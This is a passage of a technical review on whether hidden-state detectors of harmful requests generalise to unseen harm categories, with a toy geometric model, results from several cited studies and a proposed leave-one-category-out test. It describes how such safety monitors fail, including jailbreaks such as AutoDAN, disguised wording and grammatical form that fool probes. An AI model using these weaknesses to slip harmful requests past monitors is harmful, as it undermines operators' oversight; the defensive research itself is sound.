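A new category has the mean $n=g+q\,r_{\text{new}}$, and its residual is perpendicular to all the others. This mean is closer to the harmful prototype than to the origin when $n^{\top}\mu_+>\tfrac12\lVert\mu_+\rVert^2$. The left side equals 1, because $n$ and $\mu_+$ have only $g$ in common. The condition is then

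$$1>\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{q^2}{K}\right)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q^2<K.$$

With one training category, the residuals have to be shorter than the general harm component, but with ten they can be up to 3.2 times as long.

Suppose the residuals are twice as long as the general component, so $q=2$. The new category's mean is then at a squared distance of 5 from the benign mean. With one training category, its squared distance to the harmful prototype is 8, so the classifier labels it benign. With ten, that distance falls to 4.4, and the classifier labels it harmful. The new category's own residual adds 4 to each distance, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. The mistake at $K=1$ comes from the training category's residual, which moves the prototype away from every category that lacks it.

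Researchers can measure the cosine between two categories' differences from the benign mean. In the model, this cosine is $1/(1+q^2)$, so the condition $q^2<K$ requires it to exceed $1/(K+1)$, which is 0.5 for one training category and 0.09 for ten.

Individual requests scatter around their category's mean, so a detector that labels the mean correctly can still misclassify many of the requests. The table assumes the general harm component is four standard deviations long.

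| Residual length $q$ | Training categories $K$ | New category caught | Training categories caught | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 71% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4% | Almost all | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 10 | 84% | 99% | 0.9% |

Much of the poor result in the third row comes from the threshold. The detector still ranks the new category's requests above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the operator lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of benign requests, it would catch 30% of the new category.

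### Relaxing the assumptions

Training sets rarely contain equal numbers of examples from each category. If one of ten categories supplies 55% of the harmful examples and the other nine supply 5% each, the large category's residual dominates the average. The condition becomes $q^2<3.1$, as if there were about three categories. An operator who wants to cover new harms should therefore give each category mean equal weight in the average, even though this discards some information about how common each category is.

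A new category's residual may also resemble that of a training category. If the cosine between the two residuals is $c$, the condition becomes $q^2(1-2c)<K$. The classifier always labels the new mean harmful when $c$ is 0.5 or more. A negative $c$ makes the condition stricter.

The new category may also contain less of the general harm component than the training categories do. If its share is $t$ instead of 1, the prototype covers it only if $t>\tfrac12(1+q^2/K)$. With $q=2$ and ten training categories, $t$ has to exceed 0.7. Adding training categories lowers this threshold, but never below 0.5, so it can't help the prototype cover a new harm that has little in common with the old ones.

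In this model, Mahalanobis distance does not remove any of what is left of the residuals. It gives less weight to directions in which the harmful examples vary, but the differences between categories add no spread in the direction of the average residual. For example, if two categories have residuals $(q,0)$ and $(0,q)$, the average residual lies along $(1,1)$, while the categories differ only along $(1,-1)$. Mahalanobis distance can help when categories differ in size, because that breaks the symmetry.

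### How much harm categories have in common

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the first premise. Shah and colleagues used CatQA, a set of harmful questions with 11 categories and 55 subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate 10 questions from that subcategory from 10 Alpaca instructions.

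Each probe's weights form a direction. Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions the 55 directions span using singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular dimensions and ranks them by their share of the vectors' total squared length. A single dimension accounted for at least 95% in every layer except the second-to-last. If all 55 vectors had the same length and the same cosine with one another, that cosine would have to be about 0.95. The residuals in the model above would then be less than a quarter as long as the general component, and one training category would be more than enough.

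However, all 55 probes used the same 10 Alpaca instructions as their safe examples. Any difference between CatQA questions and those instructions, such as sentence form or tone, will appear in all 55 directions. The common dimension may therefore partly reflect how the questions differ from Alpaca instructions rather than whether they are harmful. This is an inference from the design, not a finding of the paper, but a simple calculation supports it. If two categories and the benign set each had 10 examples drawn from the same distribution, the two differences of means would still have an expected cosine of about 0.5, because both subtract the same benign average, including its random error.

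Other results in the paper also suggest a mixture. The words that scored highest on the probes included "say", "top" and "the", which have nothing to do with harm. CatQA's subcategories also range from terrorism to retirement planning, so harm alone is unlikely to explain why their directions are nearly identical. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe, the new probes were still accurate, and their directions again lay mostly along one dimension. CatQA's subcategories therefore share at least two differences from Alpaca. One could be harm and the other style, although harm could also take up more than one dimension.

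Pushing hidden states away from the main common direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, from 94% to 50%. This shows that the direction influences the model, but a direction that mixed harm with style could have the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues found much less agreement between categories. They also used CatQA, but computed a difference of means for each of the 11 main categories at the last token of the instruction. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions of the other categories. In the simple model, this corresponds to residuals about 0.8 times as long as the general component. A new category's mean would fall on the harmful side even with a single training category, but the detector would miss roughly three in ten of the new category's requests. These cosines may also be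 too high if every category was compared with the same harmless requests.

The average cosine for the same category was 0.89 at the end of the chat template, where the hidden state mainly reflects refusal. A detector that reads this token should extend more easily to new categories, provided the model refuses them. But some jailbreaks weaken the signal at this token, so relying on it may make harmful requests in disguised wording harder to detect.

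An average cosine also doesn't show which categories resemble each other. Zhao and colleagues again asked Qwen2 whether a request could cause harm, this time using harmful requests from the hate category and subtracting different categories' directions from the hidden states. A more effective direction makes the model answer "No" more often.

| Direction subtracted | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
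| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

If detection follows the same pattern, examples of adult content could substitute for missing examples of hate, but examples of political campaigning could not. Having a training category close to the new one would then matter more than having many training categories.

The 52% for the average direction is relevant to the second premise. Averaging kept something that the model treats as harm, but the average direction was much weaker than hate's own direction, even though hate was one of the categories averaged. The residual that averaging shrinks may also carry harm, which could explain the difference.

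### Harm in the category residuals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They avoided the problem with Alpaca by writing matched pairs, in which the harmful and the harmless request are similar in topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one is for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories, and another 100 spread roughly evenly across them, for three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

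For each category, they calculated the difference of means $v_c$ between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. The pooled pairs gave the general harm vector $v_g$. The category residual is what remains of $v_c$ after removing the part that lies along $v_g$:

$$\tilde v_c=v_c-\left(v_c^{\top}\hat v_g\right)\hat v_g,\qquad \hat v_g=\frac{v_g}{\lVert v_g\rVert}.$$

Suppose the general vector is (4, 3) and a category's vector is (5, 0). The general vector has length 5, so $\hat v_g$ is (0.8, 0.6) and the product $v_c^{\top}\hat v_g$ is 4. Removing 4 × (0.8, 0.6) from (5, 0) leaves a residual of (1.8, −2.4), which is perpendicular to the general vector. The residual's length is 3, which is 0.75 times the length of the part removed.

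Park and colleagues then added each residual to the hidden states of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If a residual contained only the topic, the model should have kept answering "No". The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the answer most often in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect.

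The order of the categories was almost the same in each model. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, although similar training data and the same kinds of pairs could also produce this agreement.

These results weaken the third premise for some categories. A prototype built without hate examples leaves out the hate residual, which is part of the evidence the model uses to recognize harm. For fraud and malware, the general component seems to account for most of that evidence, so a prototype built from other categories should miss less of it. An operator who can label only a few examples might therefore start with hate and adult content.

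The third premise could still hold for hate if its general component is large enough. The steering test cannot show whether it is, because Park and colleagues rescaled all residuals to the same length before adding them. Their results rank the residuals by effect but don't give the value of $q$ for any category.

Some of the effect may also come from topic, since the pairs don't match perfectly. For adult content, one pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama. Adding the resulting residual may lead the model to classify a harmless request as sexual and therefore harmful. A prototype built from fraud and malware would not contain this direction either, so the consequence for a detector is the same.

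The study also overstates how much the general component would overlap with a new category, because the pooled pairs include every category tested. Each category contributes about one eleventh of the general vector and so pulls the vector towards itself. In the simple model with $q=2$, a category's overlap with the general vector is 1.17 when that category is included and 0.85 when it is left out. With $q=0.8$, the difference is only about 6%. Recomputing the general vector without a category would show how much of that category's overlap remains.

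Park and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. This excluded requests that the model failed to recognise as harmful, which are likely to be more common in a new category. It also means that harm and refusal always occur together in their data. Even so, the model's harm judgements and refusals sometimes diverged. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of "could cause harm" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests.

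The researchers added a category's residual to the hidden state at a layer where the residual is perpendicular to the general harm vector. In later layers, this usually made the hidden state more similar to the general vector, and random perpendicular directions had a smaller effect. Later layers thus seem to convert some category-specific signals into the general one. A prototype from a later layer could then catch a new category whose harm is still mostly in its residual at earlier layers, which is another reason to build prototypes at several layers. But the added vectors were large, up to 60% of the hidden state's length, and the residuals in ordinary requests may have a weaker effect.

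### Harmless requests on the same topic

In the simple model, the fourth premise can fail if a category's residual represents only its topic. A typical harmless request on that topic then lies at $q\,r_k$, without the general harm component. It is closer to the harmful prototype than to the benign mean when $q^2>K$, the reverse of the earlier condition. With $q=2$ and fraud as the only training category, the classifier would act as a topic detector, flagging harmless questions about fraud and passing harmful requests about anything else.

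More categories reduce both errors, but matched benign examples can remove them. If the benign examples cover the same topics in the same proportions as the harmful ones, both class means contain the same average topic, which cancels in the difference of means and leaves only $g$. Even a classifier built from a single category then correctly labels typical harmful and harmless requests on a new topic. Park and colleagues found that real residuals also contain harm, so the cancellation would be incomplete.

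The general component may partly reflect alarming words instead of harm. In that case, a question about how to kill a computer process would also contain some of it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this with XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts. He trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each time, he held out a whole type of safe prompt, such as figurative language, together with its unsafe counterpart.

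The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's. The probes can therefore use hidden states to distinguish harm from alarming vocabulary, even in types of wording they were not trained on. This supports the fourth premise, although the held-out types were types of wording, not categories of harm.

The probes did less well in a second test, where Tsatsos applied them to 2,474 prompts from Alpaca and OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse safe requests. Their lead over text-only classifiers shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are safe. He concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the false alarms may also come from the threshold, which he fitted on XSTest, or from borderline prompts that the benchmark's automatic moderation labelled safe.

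MLPM does much better on XSTest itself, even though its examples include no XSTest prompts. With Llama, its F1 of 97.44% implies 3 false alarms among 249 safe prompts. Its training set, WildGuardMix, contains many adversarially worded benign requests, which may have had the same effect as matched examples in the simple model. The OR-Bench results suggest that MLPM may not do as well on every kind of alarming but harmless request.

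### Where the general harm component comes from

A model could acquire the general harm component while learning to predict ordinary text, or later, when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. If the component comes from refusal training, a new category that developers never trained the model to refuse may contain little of it, so a prototype may not cover that category.

The MLPM results suggest that later training matters a lot. Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo2's average F1 from 79.99% to 89.59%, and the remaining stages added only 0.59 points, for a final 90.18%. The gains differ greatly between test sets.

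| Test set | Base model | Final model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 52.99 | 76.51 | 23.52 |
| XSTest | 82.70 | 96.91 | 14.21 |
| WildJailbreak | 84.17 | 97.55 | 13.38 |
| OpenAI moderation | 61.64 | 74.21 | 12.57 |
| Aegis | 82.54 | 89.23 | 6.69 |
| HarmBench | 93.30 | 98.51 | 5.21 |
| WildGuardMix | 84.65 | 88.52 | 3.87 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.96 | 100.00 | 2.04 |

The prototypes' examples come from WildGuardMix, and on its test set the base model is less than 4 points behind the fine-tuned model. The base model evidently contains enough information to separate harmful from harmless requests when they resemble the examples. Fine-tuning helps far more on most of the other sets. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found the same pattern in all four model families they compared, where instruction-tuned models consistently had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning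 would have this effect if it brought different kinds of harmful requests closer together, for instance because the model learns to give them all the same kind of answer.

Llorente-Saguer found almost no difference between versions. Averaged over his four model families, the optimised direction had these scores:

| Version | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.981 | 0.802 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.984 | 0.813 |
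| Refusal direction removed | 0.982 | 0.777 |

Much of the conflict probably comes from how difficult the data is, since his harmful requests are plain. Fine-tuning also helps MLPM little on the plain requests in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, though those two sets don't test for false alarms. It helps much more on disguised requests and real user queries.

The choice of token also matters. Llorente-Saguer's method takes the maximum over all tokens, so it can detect a single word that indicates harm, whereas MLPM uses only the last token. A base model uses that token to predict how the text continues, which may not require assessing harm.

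AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR also don't depend on a threshold fixed before testing, while MLPM's F1 uses one learned from WildGuardMix. If a base model's scores shift between datasets, its F1 falls even when it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. AUROC changes little near its maximum, but that is a less likely explanation because the catch rates in the table are also close.

Tsatsos's results fit the view that much of the signal exists before fine-tuning. He applied each base model's probes unchanged to its instruction-tuned version and to a reasoning model derived from it by training on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, this direction rotated about as much as 38 control directions unrelated to safety, so training had changed the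 hidden states in general rather than this direction in particular.

Most plausibly, pretraining creates a general harm component, and fine-tuning makes it easier to read at the last token and more consistent across kinds of requests. If so, a prototype should extend best to categories that are new to it but that developers already train models to refuse. This fine-tuning doesn't help with a rule that only one operator has, such as a ban on gambling advice, so the operator needs labelled examples for it even if the prototype covers new categories of widely recognised harm very well.

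### Modelling benign requests alone

In a rival approach, the developer describes only what benign requests look like and flags whatever deviates from them. This requires no harmful examples. It also requires no general harm component, because harm categories can differ from one another in every respect as long as they all differ from ordinary traffic.

Llorente-Saguer tried two simple versions with 100 Alpaca instructions as the benign examples. One scored requests by their angle from the benign mean, and the other by their position along the direction in which benign requests vary most. On the full test set, AUROC stayed below 0.78 for every model, and both versions caught less than 5% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. If anything, these scores overstate how well the methods work, because he reversed a method's scores when it ranked harmful requests below benign ones, which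 a developer without harmful examples would not know to do.

Harmful requests are hard to detect by their distance from the benign mean alone, because benign requests also vary in many directions unrelated to harm. Suppose hidden states vary by one standard deviation in each of 4,096 directions, and harmful requests differ from benign ones by four standard deviations in one direction. A detector that measures only that direction has an AUROC of 0.998. A detector that uses only the benign mean has to measure the total distance from it. The squared distance averages 4,096 for benign requests, with a standard deviation of about 91, and only 16 more for harmful ones, so the AUROC is 0.55.

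The angle from the benign mean did work in a few cases. Against the safe XSTest prompts alone, it had an AUROC of 0.957 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model and 0.971 for the version without its refusal direction. The two methods tested were also very basic. Neither estimated a full covariance, which made distance useful for detecting unfamiliar images in earlier work on classifiers. The 100 instructions also cover little of what people ask a chatbot. A better model of benign requests could score well above 0.78.

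A detector that measures distance from benign traffic would flag unfamiliar requests whether or not they are harmful. If a service built one from English questions about cooking and homework, the first harmless question in Finnish about tax law might set it off. A harmful prototype would instead miss unfamiliar harms that lack the general component. An operator could use the prototype to block requests and the distance from benign traffic to choose which of the remaining requests staff should read. This would help staff find new categories that the prototype misses, so that they can label them.

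## What tests on unseen harmful requests show

Researchers have only partly tested the assumptions behind the claim that these detectors generalise to new categories of harm. Testing a detector on requests unlike its examples would check the claim directly, but most such tests change more than one thing at once. For instance, if the examples are plainly worded questions about fraud and malware from a single dataset, a new request can differ from them in topic, wording or source.

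| What is new | Example of a new request | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | A fraud question from another collection, longer and punctuated differently | Category, plain wording and policy |
| The harm category | A plain question about self-harm | Plain wording and policy |
| The style of attack | A fraud question presented as a scene in a film script | Category and policy |
| The definition of harm | A gambling question, after the operator bans gambling advice | The request itself, since only its label changes |

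If a new dataset only shifts every score up or down, an operator can correct this by moving the threshold. A new definition of harm requires new labels, however good the detector is. Only a new category tests whether the prototype contains a general harm component that other categories share.

### Leaving out one category

To isolate the effect of a new category, a researcher can remove one category from the examples and test on it:

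1. Collect harmful requests in several categories, and harmless requests on the same topics. Split both into examples and test requests.
2. Build a detector from all the examples.
3. Build a second detector without the harmful examples of one category, such as self-harm. Choose its layers, weights and threshold without them too.
4. Set both thresholds to flag the same share of ordinary harmless requests. Then compare how many self-harm test requests each detector catches, and how many harmless questions on the topic it flags.
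5. Repeat for every category.

The following invented results show why each of these numbers is needed.

| Category left out | Caught with its examples | Caught without them | Harmless requests on the topic flagged without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 92% | 88% | 2% |
| Self-harm | 90% | 55% | 1% |
| Stereotypes | 60% | 57% | 3% |
| Weapons | 94% | 93% | 40% |

The detector catches similar shares of self-harm and stereotype requests when their category is left out of training. Including examples makes self-harm requests easy to catch, but stereotype requests remain hard to catch. The last column shows that the detector flags weapons requests for their topic rather than their harmfulness, so its excellent result on that category is misleading.

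The researcher also has to decide whether to keep harmless questions about the left-out topic among the examples. In the simple model of the previous section, suppose ten categories remain, every topic has equal weight and the residuals represent only topic. If the harmless questions about self-harm are removed too, the detector correctly labels a typical harmful request on that topic, however long the residual is. If they stay, they pull the benign mean towards the topic, and the detector is right only when the residual is less than 2.3 times as long as the general harm component. Keeping them makes the test harder and more realistic, because an operator's ordinary traffic already includes harmless questions on most topics.

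Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested MLPM on unseen datasets whose harm categories overlap with those in its training data, and they conclude that it generalises best to unseen threats. Neither they nor Qiu and Li, who transferred JDPI between whole datasets, held out a harm category. The evidence that prototypes catch unseen categories is therefore indirect.

The test would not take much work. Park and colleagues' matched pairs would be a good starting point, although they include only harmful requests that the model already refused. The main difficulty is sample size. With 50 test requests in a category and a true catch rate of 85%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large drop in the catch rate.

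### Misses in familiar categories

MLPM's errors show how much harm categories differ, even when it has examples of all of them. Chrabąszcz and colleagues broke down by category the WildGuardMix requests that MLPM missed with all four main models, and the table gives nine of their 14 categories.

| Category | Missed with all four models |
|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | 23.68% |
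| Sexual content | 19.15% |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 16.67% |
| Private information about individuals | 14.81% |
| Copyright violations | 12.90% |
| Mental health and over-reliance | 10.64% |
| Toxic language and hate speech | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | 0% |
| Violence and physical harm | 0% |

A request counts as missed here only if all four versions of the detector get it wrong. Any single version's miss rate is at least as high and may be much higher, so even where the reported rate is zero, as for cyberattacks, individual versions may miss some requests. The categories are also small, averaging about 54 of the test set's 754 harmful requests. With zero misses among 54 requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

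The training examples also came from WildGuardMix, so these misses cannot be explained by whole categories being absent from training. Chrabąszcz and colleagues point out that the difficult categories often involve subtle harm, which human annotators also disagree about. The contrast between stereotypes and hate speech supports this explanation, because the topics are similar but hate speech is usually more openly harmful. MLPM may therefore detect openly harmful requests from a new category more easily than subtle ones from a familiar category.

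This also complicates any test that leaves out a category. If a researcher removed all examples of stereotypes and MLPM then missed a quarter of stereotype requests, it would be doing no worse than it does now.

### MLPM with other training data

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested generalisation across datasets by training MLPM on Aegis or ToxicChat instead of WildGuardMix and keeping the same eight test sets. They trained logistic regression and XGBoost on the same data, each using a single layer. Each table cell gives the average F1 for MLPM, logistic regression and XGBoost, in that order.

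| Training data | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 82.0 / 74.3 / 79.7 | 80.4 / 72.6 / 76.4 | 82.4 / 75.9 / 82.5 | 79.9 / 75.2 / 78.0 |
| ToxicChat | 82.4 / 74.4 / 70.5 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 60.6 | 84.3 / 80.6 / 74.8 | 76.8 / 72.1 / 66.2 |

MLPM has the highest average in seven of the eight combinations. Its largest lead is with Llama trained on ToxicChat, where it beats logistic regression by 8 points and XGBoost by 12. With WildGuardMix as the training data, those leads are only 3.8 and 2.3 points. MLPM's advantage over XGBoost is thus much larger with ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot queries labelled for toxicity and differs more from most of the test sets.

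The exception is OLMo2 trained on Aegis, where XGBoost and MLPM tie on average. On HarmBench, XGBoost has an F1 of 94.01% and MLPM only 77.44%. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so there can be no false alarms and F1 converts directly to recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

XGBoost catches 89% of the prompts and MLPM catches 63%, which is 212 and 151 out of 239.

XGBoost may do better on HarmBench because it flags more requests of every kind. On ToxicChat, where most requests are benign, its F1 is 59% and MLPM's is 73%. On the OpenAI moderation set, which is also mostly benign, XGBoost is 6 points behind. With Mistral trained on Aegis, XGBoost also does better on HarmBench, catching 94% of requests to MLPM's 62%, but it is 24 points behind on ToxicChat. Without AUROC scores, it is unclear which detector ranks unfamiliar requests better.

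The choice of training data also matters more than the choice of classifier. With Llama, MLPM catches 237 of the 239 HarmBench prompts when trained on WildGuardMix, 198 when trained on Aegis and 148 when trained on ToxicChat. A developer who compares detectors trained on only one dataset could miss the largest source of error.

Some of this error comes from differences in how datasets define harm. MLPM with Llama has an F1 of 90.1% on Aegis when it is trained on Aegis, but 71.0% when it is trained on ToxicChat, which is lower than the 78.7% a detector would score by flagging every request. F1 on ToxicChat also falls, from 83.7% to 62.5%, when the training data is Aegis instead of ToxicChat. Aegis's annotators used a broad safety taxonomy, while ToxicChat's labelled toxicity, so a detector can match one set of labels and still be wrong by the other. The datasets also differ in writing style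 and in their share of benign requests, and this experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Training on more datasets does not always improve generalisation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained MLPM on Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix together, and the table compares this with training on WildGuardMix alone. The last two columns show averages over the five test sets that do not correspond to any of the training data.

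| Model | ToxicChat F1, WildGuardMix only | ToxicChat F1, all three | Other five sets, WildGuardMix only | Other five sets, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 69.2 | 77.6 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | 66.3 | 76.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| OLMo2 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 93.4 | 91.1 |

The extra data raise F1 on ToxicChat by 5 to 10 points but lower it by 1 to 2 points on sets that remain unseen. One possible reason is that a single pair of means averages conflicting labels. Another is that ToxicChat's many benign requests make the detector flag less often, which lowers F1 most on sets where nearly every request is harmful. An operator who adds examples of local traffic should therefore keep a separate test set for the harms already covered.

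### JDPI's transfers between datasets

Qiu and Li tested JDPI on all 12 ordered pairs of its four datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned the sentence encoder, built the prototypes and chose the threshold on the first dataset, then applied all three unchanged to the second. They again compared JDPI with a linear classifier on the same encoder.

JDPI was more accurate than the classifier in eight of the 12 transfers, and its average lead across all 12 was 1.59 points. Most of this lead came from two transfers with TomGibbs as the source, where JDPI beat the classifier by 9.59 points on WildGuardMix and 5.74 points on BeaverTailsQA. Its average lead over the other ten was about 0.4 points. Qiu and Li used one random seed, so a difference that small could easily disappear or change sign if they repeated the training.

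The types of error also differ. The table gives JDPI's averages on the datasets it was trained on and both methods' averages over the 12 transfers.

| Detector | Test data | Harmful missed | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDPI | Same dataset | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| JDPI | Another dataset | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Linear classifier | Another dataset | 16.7% | 47.3% |

On an unfamiliar dataset, JDPI raises fewer false alarms than the classifier but misses more harmful requests. JDPI's average lead in AUROC is only 0.0055, which suggests that this difference is mostly due to the prototype rule having a higher bar for flagging any request. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar data is far larger than the difference between the two methods. A detector that flags a third of harmless requests is unusable on ordinary traffic until the operator resets its threshold.

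These transfers also combine nearly every kind of change. In BeaverTailsQA, the label depends on the answer as well as the question, so moving to or from it changes both the format and the definition of harm. TomGibbs adds attacks based on word substitution. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both contain attacks written with tactics that researchers collected from real conversations, so transfer between them is a milder test.

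A threshold can fail even when the underlying requests are familiar. Qiu and Li kept the thresholds they had chosen on complete prompts and replayed TomGibbs conversations one user turn at a time, counting a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged any turn. The linear classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or not. When JDPI scored each turn alone, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6% of harmful ones. When it scored all the user's turns so far, it flagged 22% of harmless conversations and missed 4% of harmful ones. Each turn gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm, so an operator who screens conversations needs a threshold chosen on conversations.

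JDPI uses a sentence encoder, so its results give little evidence about how well prototypes in a language model's own hidden states transfer. They do suggest that a rule based on nearby prototypes is not enough by itself to handle unfamiliar data.

### Probes that learn the form of a request

A detector may also succeed on its own dataset without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that this usually happens when researchers train a probe to separate one harmful dataset from one benign dataset. They tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last token's hidden state in the last layer. Their main probe was a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the classes by the widest margin. They used at most 500 examples from each dataset.

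Accuracy was at least 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. But classifiers that only counted words, word pairs or word triples also scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. A near-perfect score on such data therefore doesn't show that a probe uses more than vocabulary. AdvBench contains an even simpler cue, the final full stops that Llorente-Saguer had to remove.

The word-count comparison does not prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The results on other datasets are stronger evidence against the probes. Wang and colleagues trained probes with Alpaca as the benign data and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful data, then tested them on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, which, like Alpaca, contains ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for two Llama models.

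| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy on the same datasets | Dolly flagged (benign) | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama, 70 billion | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

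Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which depends on the threshold. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain the misses, however, because in nine of their 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the harmful requests would also flag more of the harmless instructions.

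Grammatical form is probably the reason. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca can separate them by learning that questions are harmful and instructions are benign, and it will then classify a harmful instruction as benign. Llorente-Saguer's results fit this explanation. His examples, from AdvBench and Alpaca, were instructions in both classes, and the resulting directions worked well on HarmBench.

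Wang and colleagues tested the role of form directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword these cleaned requests to remove the original sentence pattern too. The table shows how often probes trained on the original harmful dataset and Alpaca flagged each version. Every request in the last two columns is harmless.

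| Model | Dataset | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned requests flagged | Cleaned and reworded requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
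| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless requests that kept the form of harmful ones but almost none of them once the form had changed, so form alone was enough for these probes to flag a request.

The cleaned requests are imperfect controls. The instructions to GPT-4o called for replacements that resembled the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some requests are odd and may still sound suspicious. Alpaca's instructions were written by an OpenAI model, so the probe may also classify GPT-4o's rewordings as benign simply because they resemble Alpaca. Having GPT-4o reword the original requests while keeping them harmful would show whether the probe still catches them.

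Changing the layer or the classifier did not solve the problem. When BeaverTailsEval was the harmful training data, probes on the first, middle and last layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 23%, 32% and 42% of AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on cleaned requests. Instruction tuning also made little difference, since the base version of Llama caught 47% compared with 42% for the tuned one.

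Wang and colleagues did not test prototypes, but the nearest-mean rule does nothing to prevent this error. A difference in form between harmful and benign data can end up in the component that all harm categories share, as with the probes that Shah and colleagues trained against Alpaca. Adding more categories from the same source does not remove it. A harmful prototype built only from questions might even pass a leave-one-category-out test if the left-out category also consisted of questions. The benign data in that test therefore have to match the harmful data in form as well as in topic.

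Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe. The models classified at least 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench correctly, and made almost no mistakes on Alpaca or Dolly. The models therefore contain the information needed for a better detector, though this comparison used only plain requests. The researchers also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that harmful requests and their cleaned versions overlapped. This overlap is weaker evidence, because such a plot keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most. The two classes could still separate along a direction with less variance, where Mahalanobis distance has an advantage.

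### Training data with harmless look-alikes

These failures may come from the training examples rather than from probing itself. If every benign example is an Alpaca instruction, a probe isn't trained to recognize that some alarming requests are harmless. WildGuardMix is larger and more varied, and its benign examples include requests written to resemble attacks.

XSTest includes safe prompts that sound unsafe, so it can be used to check this. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, while MLPM with Llama, trained on WildGuardMix, flagged about 1%. The classifiers differ as well as the training examples, so this comparison alone does not show whether the training examples explain the gap. Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed only the training data. Each cell gives F1 on XSTest for MLPM, then for single-layer logistic regression.

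| Training data | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
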